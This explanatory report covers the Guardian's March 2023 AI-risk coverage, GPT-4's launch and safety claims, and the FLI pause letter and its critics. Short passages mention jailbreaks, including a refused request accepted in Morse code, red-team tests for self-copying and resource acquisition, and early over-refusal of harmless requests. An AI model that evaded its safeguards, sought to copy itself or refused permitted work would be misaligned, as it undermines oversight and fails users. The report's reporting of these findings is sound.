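# The Guardian on AI risk in March 2023: GPT-4 and the pause letter

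## What did the Guardian publish about AI risk in March 2023?

In March 2023 the Guardian, a British daily newspaper, covered two events that brought the dangers of artificial intelligence into the general news. On 14 March the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a system trained on text to predict what comes next that can then write and answer questions. About two weeks later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

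The Guardian's own pages were not accessible, so this account of its coverage relies entirely on other sources: bibliographies that give an article's author and date, mentions by writers elsewhere, and a notice from an author's own research centre. These can show that an article appeared, and usually when, but they are much weaker evidence of its content. A headline shows at most an article's frame, the angle from which it presents its subject (for example, as a danger or as a product), not its argument.

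### The newspaper and its kinds of article

The Guardian began in Manchester in 1821 and is now based in London. Its readers are mostly on the centre-left of British politics. It belongs to the Scott Trust, whose purpose since 1936 has been to protect the paper from commercial and political interference. It sold about 105,000 printed copies a day in July 2021, the latest month for which a figure is available. Its online reach is far larger. A 2018 report on newspaper audiences put the total at more than 23 million British adults a month. Most readers therefore see Guardian articles on its website, and the records below don't show which articles also ran in print.

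A news report covers what happened and what people said about it, normally under the journalist's name. Signed comment gives its author's opinion, and the author is often an outsider such as an academic or a campaigner. A long read is an extended essay or piece of reporting, also signed. A leader is an unsigned editorial, headed "The Guardian view", that gives the newspaper's own opinion. A claim that the Guardian itself warned about AI therefore has to rest on a leader, because a column by a worried professor is evidence only of the professor's opinion.

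"AI risk" can refer to existential risk or to present harms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, exploited labour and false information. People who agreed in March 2023 that AI was dangerous could still disagree sharply about which of these they meant.

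### The month in dates

ChatGPT was already in the news when the Guardian published its March articles. OpenAI had opened the chatbot to the public on 30 November 2022, and online news coverage of it picked up in January and February, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Guardian article on record |
|---|---|---|
| March, day unknown | | Article by Emily Bell |
| 14 March | OpenAI announces GPT-4 | News report by Alex Hern and Johana Bhuiyan |
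| 16 March | | Long read by James Bridle |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter | |
| 29 March | The letter reaches the public; the first critics reply | News report by Alex Hern |
| 31 March | FLI sends its subscribers a newsletter about the letter | News report by Kari Paul (31 March or 1 April) |
| 2 April | | Comment by Stuart Russell |

Capelouto (2023) reported OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 for the news site Semafor on Tuesday 14 March, in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'*.

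The letter's date is harder to establish. FLI's page gives its publication date as 22 March. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of why early signatories signed the letter, gives the same date. The Columbia Journalism Review's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news*, published on 13 April 2023, describes the letter as "three weeks" old, which points to the same week.

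The evidence for 29 March is better because it comes from people reacting at the time. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a link to the text on a discussion forum at 04:04 that day. According to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the signatories co-signed on 29 March. Reports in the New York Times and the Guardian have the same date, as does the earliest criticism. The press is unlikely to have missed a letter with Elon Musk's name on it for a week. The writers who give 22 March probably took the date from FLI's label, in which case they are not independent evidence for it.

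The later date also fits Struckman and Kupiec's report that FLI had gathered signatures from hundreds of researchers "weeks before the letter was published". The letter names GPT-4, which OpenAI announced on 14 March. That was fifteen days before 29 March but only eight days before 22 March, which is hardly "weeks". This does not settle the question, since FLI may have approached people with an earlier draft, but the letter was still most likely dated 22 March and released on 29 March.

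Critics responded to the letter at once. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a rebuttal on 29 March, according to Struckman and Kupiec's reference list. The linguist Emily Bender objected on Twitter. She had co-written the Stochastic Parrots paper, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that FLI's letter cited. By 31 March or 1 April, the Guardian was covering the dispute as a news story. In those same weeks the British government published a white paper setting out its policy plans for AI, which gave the London newspaper a domestic reason to follow the subject as well.

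### The articles that other sources record

Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Guardian journalists had found ChatGPT making up entire Guardian articles and bylines. Citations from this period therefore need checking, because a cited Guardian article on AI might not exist. Every article named here has a record outside the paper. The list omits one comment piece that appeared in search listings for March, because no such record of it was found.

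Emily Bell, who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, warned in a Guardian article that AI chat engines could create a new "fake news frenzy", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Review's piece of 13 April doesn't give the article's title and dates it only to "last month". The piece also cites Joan Donovan, a disinformation researcher at Harvard, who said that such programs cannot tell true information from false. This suggests that Bell was writing about a present harm. The Review is unlikely to be wrong about who wrote the article, since it and the Tow Center both belong to Columbia.

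Alex Hern and Johana Bhuiyan reported GPT-4's release the same day, under a headline that attributed to OpenAI the claim that the model was more creative than before and "less likely to invent facts". *Exploring ChatGPT and its Impact on Society* (2024), a review article in a scholarly journal, cites their report in its bibliography. The bibliography entry doesn't show whether the reporters tested OpenAI's claim about accuracy or quoted anyone who doubted it.

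James Bridle's long read followed on 16 March. Axbom (2023), in an informal online note of 23 April, recommended it as a good piece on the history, hype, dangers and promises of AI. The note is enough to establish the author and date, but its description of the contents is only one reader's impression. It does suggest that the essay covered more than a single product launch.

Two news reports deal with the pause letter. Alex Hern's, dated 29 March, has the headline "Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI 'digital minds'". The phrase "digital minds" comes from a sentence in FLI's letter about a race between laboratories. Kari Paul then reported on the reaction, under the headline "Letter signed by Elon Musk demanding AI research pause sparks controversy". The web address of Paul's report contains the date 31 March, but the published reference to it gives 1 April, perhaps because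 it went online late in the American day. Later writers have cited the report for the criticism that the letter drew attention away from more immediate problems such as algorithmic bias, the unfair treatment of some groups by automated systems. The Guardian therefore seems to have reported the critics' case within about three days of the letter's release.

Musk's name is in both headlines. Struckman and Kupiec noticed that the wider public reaction also focused on a few famous signatories, such as Musk and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, with almost no attention to the hundreds of researchers who had signed early. Two headlines are too few to show that the Guardian's coverage had the same fault, since the articles themselves may have named many other people.

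Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, told subscribers on 31 March that the Financial Times, Wired, the New York Times "and a dozen others" had covered the letter. The Guardian is not named, but Hern's report was two days old by then and could easily be among the dozen, so the omission is no reason to doubt that it ran.

Stuart Russell's comment article appeared on 2 April, just after the month ended, but it was part of the same burst of coverage and is better documented by outside sources than any other item here. Russell, a British computer scientist, had signed the letter. Struckman and Kupiec list the article among their references, and Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced it three days after publication. According to the centre's summary, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), Russell explained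 why hundreds of researchers had signed and argued that governments must step in if large technology companies refuse to see the risks. Struckman and Kupiec also quote Russell as saying that GPT-4 had a limited ability to form and carry out complex plans, but that nobody could easily promise the same of later releases. Both sources credit the Guardian, although 2 April was a Sunday, when its sister paper The Observer appeared in print and the Guardian did not.

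This list is a minimum because it includes only articles that outside sources cited for their own purposes, such as footnoting a review of ChatGPT, documenting the dispute over the letter or recommending an essay. That favours articles about GPT-4 and the letter. A Guardian report from the same weeks on automated welfare decisions, or on the pay of workers who label training data, could have dealt directly with AI risk without being cited in such sources. For the same reason, the list doesn't show how the paper's coverage was divided between news and comment.

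### Did the Guardian publish a leader on AI that month?

Searches found no Guardian editorial on AI from March 2023. The listings showed one dated 10 February and another dated 7 April, with none in between. Both dates come only from the listings.

This does not prove that the Guardian published no leader. Outside bibliographies are little help, because those that cite the Guardian at all cite it rarely. *Exploring ChatGPT and its Impact on Society* has 72 references, only one of them to the Guardian, and Struckman and Kupiec also cite the Guardian only once, for Russell's article. With so few Guardian items, these lists would probably omit a leader even if one had been printed. Leaders are also harder to trace than other articles because they have no named author whose list of publications might include them. A complete dated index of the Guardian's leaders would settle the question.

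The lack of a recorded Guardian editorial on the letter in March may mean little. The letter became public on a Wednesday, with only two more printed issues to come that month, on Thursday 30 and Friday 31, so an editorial could easily have waited until April. The leader writers had more than two weeks of March to take up GPT-4, but if they did, the editorial does not appear in the sources outside the paper. The opinions on record from that month are in signed work by Bell and Bridle and cannot be taken as the newspaper's view.

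## What did OpenAI release, and what did it say about the dangers?

OpenAI published three documents with GPT-4: an announcement for general readers, a technical report with the test results, and a system card describing the model's risks and OpenAI's efforts to reduce them. Launch-day press reports drew heavily on this material. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, says the release influenced the whole industry by presenting test scores, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together.

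### What GPT-4 could do

GPT-4 could take text and images as input, and it replied in text. At launch the public could use only text input, while OpenAI tested image input with a single partner. But Capelouto listed understanding images among the new model's abilities. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, got access with a usage cap, and software developers had to join a waiting list.

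The standard GPT-4 had room for 8,192 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. That is about 6,000 English words, at the usual rate of about three-quarters of a word per token. A second version, which OpenAI offered only to a limited group, had room for 32,768 tokens, or about 50 pages. Popular Science's *The next version of ChatGPT is live* put GPT-4's limit at upwards of 25,000 words, about eight times that of GPT-3.5, the earlier model behind ChatGPT. That figure fits the second version.

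OpenAI conceded that people might hardly notice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in casual conversation. It used exams written for humans to show the difference. On a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass to practise, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. The technical report has similar comparisons for other exams. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 reached about the 88th percentile and GPT-3.5 about the 40th. But GPT-4 did no better on the writing part of the GRE, a test for graduate school, where both models scored at about the 54th percentile.

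OpenAI also translated a set of 14,000 multiple-choice problems on 57 subjects into 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Welsh, Latvian and Swahili, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 had done in English.

The bar exam result attracted the most scrutiny. A percentile depends on the comparison group. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training other models for the same exam, summarises a reanalysis by Martínez that used more representative groups. In that analysis, GPT-4 fell to the 68th percentile among people who sat the exam in July and to the 45th among qualified attorneys, or the 15th on the written parts. The model still did far better than GPT-3.5, but "top 10%" overstated how it compared with working lawyers.

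*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, raises a different problem, that a high score may show memory more than skill if the model met the exam questions in its training text. The study overstates OpenAI's silence about whether this happened with the bar exam. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems in training, and according to the technical report it reran each exam without them and kept the lower of the two scores. OpenAI did not publish the training text, so outsiders could not check how well it had identified those problems.

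These results are now out of date. By late 2026 the leading models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### The two safety figures

OpenAI made its two best-known safety claims about GPT-4 on its product page. In internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content, and its answers were 40% more likely to be factual. Popular Science repeated both figures, which came from separate tests, neither of which measured ordinary use.

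The 82% figure concerns material that OpenAI's rules forbid. OpenAI tested each model on what it called a challenging set of prompts, meant to draw out unsafe answers, and counted how often the model behaved incorrectly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* shows the results in a bar chart with a scale up to 50% but no numbers on the bars. OpenAI never stated the starting rate, so readers can only estimate it from the chart.

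The 82% is a relative reduction, so anyone judging how dangerous the new model is also needs to know how often GPT-3.5 failed. If GPT-3.5 had given a forbidden answer to 100 requests out of 1,000, an 82% cut would leave 18 failures. If it had failed only 10 times, the same cut would leave about two.

If GPT-3.5's bar fits on the chart's scale, which ends at 50%, GPT-4 failed on at most about 9% of these prompts. It probably failed less often in everyday use, since most people don't ask for forbidden material, but a determined user could try many times.

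OpenAI did publish both models' rates for another test in the same document. When given text openings from a public collection that tend to provoke abusive language, GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%. That is a relative reduction of 89%, larger than the widely quoted 82%, or just under six fewer toxic texts per hundred.

OpenAI achieved these reductions mainly in the last stage of training. Human workers ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. OpenAI then adjusted GPT-4 to score well with that second model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked less well where the workers' instructions were vague, and it made an early version refuse harmless requests. OpenAI therefore also had a copy of GPT-4 classify each answer using a written rubric, for example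 as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or forbidden content. It used these classifications to reward refusals of harmful requests and penalise refusals of safe ones.

The 40% figure came from questions that OpenAI had designed to trip models up. The technical report describes nine sets of them, on subjects such as history and science, scored by whether the model's answers agreed with ideal human ones. It also gives the gain as 19 percentage points. If that is a 40% improvement, GPT-3.5 scored just under half and GPT-4 about two-thirds, so GPT-4 still failed about a third of the time on these questions. The claim "40% more likely to produce factual responses" leaves out this failure rate, and it could easily lead a reader to expect the same gain on everyday questions.

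A week after the launch, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published a test that seemed to show the opposite (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023, in *Misinformation Monitor*). In January, its staff had prompted ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write up 100 false stories from NewsGuard's catalogue, and the chatbot wrote 80 of them. GPT-4 wrote all 100. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) contrasted this result with OpenAI's 40% figure and added that GPT-4's versions were more persuasive and carried fewer disclosures.

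The two results are compatible because OpenAI measured whether GPT-4 answered factual questions correctly, whereas NewsGuard measured whether it would write falsehoods on request, and a more capable model can do both better. NewsGuard's result is harder to reconcile with the 82% figure, which was also about refusing bad requests. The most likely explanation is that few of OpenAI's test prompts resembled NewsGuard's.

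### The dangers OpenAI listed

The first limitation OpenAI listed in its announcement was that GPT-4 "hallucinates", the field's word for presenting false statements as true. The model also makes reasoning errors. OpenAI advised great care when the stakes were high, such as having a person review the output or not using the model at all. Fortune (2023) reported this warning on launch day, along with a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the model was "still flawed, still limited".

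Safety training had also made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. Before this last stage of training, its confidence in an answer had generally matched its chance of being right.

In the system card, OpenAI linked this kind of error to "overreliance", in which people trust a model too much and stop checking its answers. GPT-4's mistakes were often more believable than those of earlier models because they came in an authoritative tone or among accurate details. Even its hedging could increase overreliance if users took the caution as a sign that they could trust the rest of what it said.

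In the announcement, OpenAI said only that the model's output had various biases and that it had more to do. In a footnote to the system card, it added that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view. It expected them to make mistakes elsewhere, such as classing a text as hateful when people in another culture would not.

OpenAI put much more effort into addressing misuse. Over 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to make the model do harm, and OpenAI used their findings to train it to refuse requests such as how to make dangerous chemicals. OpenAI acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, still worked. In one example, added later to the system card, GPT-4 sometimes refused a request in English for an image but accepted it in Morse code. An outside group also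 tested early versions for risky autonomous behaviour, such as copying themselves or acquiring resources, and found them ineffective at it.

OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect even jobs that require years of education, such as legal work, and noted that automation had increased inequality in the past. It also warned that if many banks relied on the same model to assess their risks, they could all make the same mistake at once.

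OpenAI also worried about how the launch would affect its competitors. A race between developers could lower safety standards and bring more powerful systems sooner, which the company called acceleration risk. It said this was one reason it had spent six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to estimate how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months or running a quieter publicity campaign would reduce acceleration. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying it had tried to balance limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from real ones. Two weeks later the pause letter also asked for a six-month delay, but for systems more powerful than GPT-4.

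Most of the dangers OpenAI listed are present harms or misuse by people. Only the tests of autonomous behaviour and the worry about a race come close to the existential risks that some of the letter's signatories had in mind.

### What OpenAI withheld

The technical report omits GPT-4's size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the training method and how OpenAI built the training data. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It said only that the data included publicly available material, such as text from the internet, and material it had licensed. Outsiders knew little more over a year later. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an entry in an index that scores AI companies on transparency, gave the company zero for disclosing the licences on its data and marked many items "Not disclosed".

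OpenAI was more open about how predictable the training had been. It had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It regarded such forecasts as important for safety, since developers can prepare for abilities they know a model will have. But they can't work out those abilities from a loss figure alone, and OpenAI acknowledged that some remained hard to predict. On one test of reasoning, models had done steadily worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

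OpenAI's reporting was less open than the praise in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* suggests. The company was frank about how GPT-4 behaved and where it failed, but its secrecy left outside researchers with little they could use to investigate why.

### Microsoft's "sparks" claim

OpenAI described GPT-4 as less capable than humans in many real-world situations. Researchers at Microsoft, which was using the model in its Bing search engine, made a bolder claim that same month in a 155-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers took human-level ability as their standard and saw a first spark of AGI in GPT-4.

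The evidence came from a wide range of tasks. Tech Newsday reported that GPT-4 solved new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special instruction, and that the researchers judged its performance "strikingly close to human-level". In one test, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. WinBuzzer (2023) reported that the researchers found the answer ingenious, and that critics thought the researchers were overreaching.

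Few people could check the work. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) reports that the researchers had spent six months with an unrestricted version from before the final training. A member of the public who tried the same tasks would therefore have been using a different model. The training data was also secret, so nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that the tasks were new to GPT-4. The researchers worked for a company with a commercial interest in the model's success.

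The main objection, however, was to the idea of AGI itself. A Columbia Engineering article on why experts were sceptical pointed out that the term has no concrete definition and that the researchers relied partly on GPT-4 beating most humans at standardised tests such as the bar exam. In the same article, Noah Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, objected to applying a notion about humans too easily to machines. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much else that a lawyer's job requires, so the exam is a reasonable way to judge people. Nobody had shown that the same is true of a language model, and there was reason to doubt it, because GPT-4 made simple errors of reasoning despite its high exam marks.

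## What did the pause letter ask for, and why did researchers it cited object?

The pause letter is under 700 words long without its notes. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a page dated 31 March that answers critics. The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign it.

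### The argument of the letter

The letter's premise is that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could be a grave danger to society and humanity. In a note, the Future of Life Institute cited twelve works in support, including the Stochastic Parrots paper and books by two signatories, Russell and Tegmark. The letter also claimed that current systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks. For this it cited only OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Microsoft's "sparks" paper, both from companies with a stake in the model.

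In the letter's opening paragraph, FLI also described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already announced that "a race starts today" when the company launched its new Bing search engine, according to Struckman and Kupiec. FLI addressed every laboratory at once because a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors.

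In the letter, FLI then asked four questions, about machines flooding the public with propaganda, automating all jobs, replacing humans and taking control of civilisation. It argued that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. It also said developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that they need more confidence when the possible effects are greater. OpenAI had written that independent review before training, and agreed limits on the growth of computing power, might become important "at some point", and FLI replied that "that point is now".

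The letter called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. The proposal would have allowed GPT-4 to stay on sale and most AI research to continue.

James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital law at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a pause was a good idea but that the letter was vague and did not take the regulatory problems seriously. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because FLI did not explain how anyone would verify the pause or which governments would have to act. Grimmelmann also called Musk hypocritical for signing, because Tesla had fought against accountability for its self-driving software, but that has no bearing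 on whether a pause was wise.

The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Systems that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. In a note, FLI claimed ample legal precedent for this, citing as its example AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles set a much lower standard, requiring only that systems pose no "unreasonable" safety risk.

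The letter also asked developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and watermarks that help people tell real material from synthetic. FLI wanted audits and certification, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. In its answers to critics, it conceded that all this would take longer than six months. It mainly hoped the companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely.

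FLI cited research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by combining genetic material from different sources, as a precedent. Biologists had halted some of these experiments in the 1970s, and scientists at a 1975 conference in Asilomar agreed on rules for continuing the research. But most of those biologists worked in universities. The AI laboratories had products on the market and investors to satisfy, so a voluntary halt would have cost them far more.

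### Who signed, and why

On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the image-generator company Stability AI. Two days later, Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported more than 2,000. FLI counted 27,565 on 5 May 2023 and 31,810 in August 2026. Struckman and Kupiec give over 50,000 within two months, which does not fit FLI's figures unless their count includes names that FLI had not yet checked.

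Verifying signatures was a problem from the start. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cites a Vice report that some signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, China's president. FLI said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that people had maliciously added names. It then tightened its checks but vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

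Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company had not signed the letter. Their companies would have had to carry out the pause.

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. The study was coursework, and those who replied may care more than the rest. But it is much better evidence of the signatories' views than the letter, which few of them helped write.

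Almost none of these signatories expected a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic outlook. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he valued a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

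Many signed the letter to influence companies, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he expected change to come from regulation rather than from a thousand signatures. Others hoped the public would pay attention, and Joe Kwon, a researcher, would have been content with that even if the moratorium failed.

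They worried about speed because people understood so little about the systems. Russell had asked Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of Microsoft's "sparks" paper, whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals of its own, and Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing a reward, said this might be dangerous because designers cannot know beforehand how a system will best satisfy the objective they wrote down. He also complained that AI developers were letting the public test their systems, which civil engineers do not do with a new kind of bridge.

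A few signatories were concerned about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build more powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind. Far more talked about false information, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of low-paid content moderators abroad, a concern that the letter's best-known critics shared.

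### What the cited researchers had written

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models had become too big. BERT, a leading model in 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In 2021, Google's Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion.

Their argument began with carbon emissions. Earlier researchers had estimated that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. That procedure was unusually energy-intensive, but the authors were mainly concerned that people in the Maldives or Sudan would suffer from a warming climate while companies built the largest models for speakers of other languages.

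The training datasets were also too large for anyone to know what was in them. Even a huge collection of internet text over-represents younger people and rich countries, and in English it over-represents racist and misogynistic views. A model trained on it reproduces these biases and can amplify them. The paper recommended collecting only as much text as developers could document.

The paper's title comes from its description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which learns which words tend to follow which but has no access to what they mean. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Readers still find meaning and intention in the model's fluent output, because that is how people understand language. No one is accountable for whether the output is true. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned "good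 morning" into "attack them".

FLI cited this paper for the letter's opening sentence, about the risks of systems with human-competitive intelligence. Tegmark told Reuters that a citation meant only that the cited researcher endorsed that one sentence. Even by that standard, the citation was a poor fit. The paper supports the claim that language models can do serious harm, but it denies that they understand language at all and attributes the harm partly to people's belief that they do.

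### Their reply

The four authors, including Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", responded jointly on 31 March. They published their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. FLI had warned of "digital minds" that nobody could control. The four authors thought such language drew attention away from the companies that chose to build and sell the systems.

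They accused FLI of ignoring worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This is only partly fair. FLI had written nothing about exploited workers or stolen data, but its first question was about "propaganda and untruth", and it had objected to leaving decisions to technology leaders.

The researchers wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They said companies should have to disclose their training data and model designs, most of which OpenAI had kept secret for GPT-4. They also said people should always be able to tell when media is synthetic, and companies should be responsible for what their products generate.

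They also attacked FLI's philosophy. In *AI as Symptom and Dream*, Wertheim quotes them calling FLI a "longtermist organization" and expressing dismay at the letter's "positive media coverage". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports that critics trace longtermism's roots to the eugenics movement. FLI's longtermism may help explain why it chose the dangers it warned about, but it is not an argument against a pause, and most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from had other reasons for wanting one.

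Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work FLI had also cited, objected as well. She argued in a paper that existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and that it need not reach human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, another cited researcher, stood by the letter and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

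### Where the two sides disagreed

The dispute was partly about which harms should get attention. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Scientific American later published a fuller version of the argument, which listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. If legislators have time for only one AI law, a law about future systems may not address any of these.

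The Future of Life Institute replied that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms. Bengio made a similar case in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, citing discrimination and military drones as harms that regulation would reduce. VentureBeat reported later in 2023 that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, also thought present harms and uncertain future risks both needed urgent attention.

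Neither side offered evidence about how legislators divide their time, so the claim of distraction remained a plausible guess. It was stronger against the letter's main demand, a six-month halt to training, than against the regulations the letter listed. A halt would not have helped someone already denied a home by faulty software, but liability rules might have.

The critics also thought the warning worked as advertising. In a post quoted by Tech Policy Press, Bender welcomed the question about propaganda but called the ones after it "unhinged AI hype, helping those building this stuff sell it". Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, expected the letter to benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a rebuttal written for AI Snake Oil on the day of the letter's release, he and Sayash Kapoor accepted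 that misinformation, the effect on jobs and safety were real risks, but not in the way FLI implied.

FLI replied that it assumed developers could build AI as capable as the best humans at almost any task, and sooner than many people thought. It admitted it might be wrong, but argued that less capable systems were dangerous enough. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could propose new biochemical weapons.

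Much of the charge that the letter was hype has not held up. Within four years, leading systems gained abilities far beyond GPT-4's, as FLI had feared. The critics were right that FLI relied on the developers' own accounts of GPT-4, and a frightening account can still help sell a product, but the heads of the largest developers had declined to sign the letter. The charge better fitted the statement about extinction that industry leaders signed in May 2023. Dylan Baker of DAIR called that statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*.

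Musk's role added to the suspicion. The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms in 2018. His grudge against the market leader is a reason to examine carefully a proposal to halt OpenAI's next model, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of academics signed.

Mitchell also made the practical objection that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. Regulators can measure computation more easily than intelligence. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used for GPT-4, so no outsider could have set the threshold at that level. Better training methods can also produce a stronger model with the same computation.

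The two sides still agreed on some points about regulation. The four authors supported several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, and said they had proposed them in 2021, though their paper from that year lists watermarking as a question for further work. Both sides wanted companies to answer for the harm they cause, and both opposed leaving the decisions to technology executives. The 2021 paper also urged researchers to back away from ever larger models, which is close to FLI's call for "stepping back" from the race to build them.

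FLI wanted the law to limit training, before a dangerous system existed, while the authors and their allies wanted it to regulate existing companies and products. A government could have done both. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* recommended building on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House had published in October 2022.

### What became of the demand

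No pause followed, and governments imposed no moratorium. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk said in June that he had not expected anyone to agree to a pause. Other signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec the same. Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down a little, but admitted that nobody could know.

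In 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a broader demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. The Decoder reported more than 1,000 expert and public supporters at first, and FLI listed 134,015 signatures by August 2026, over four times as many as the pause letter had. The ban had no fixed period and would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely. That removed a weakness of the 2023 letter, whose six-month period was not tied to whether anyone had made the systems safe.

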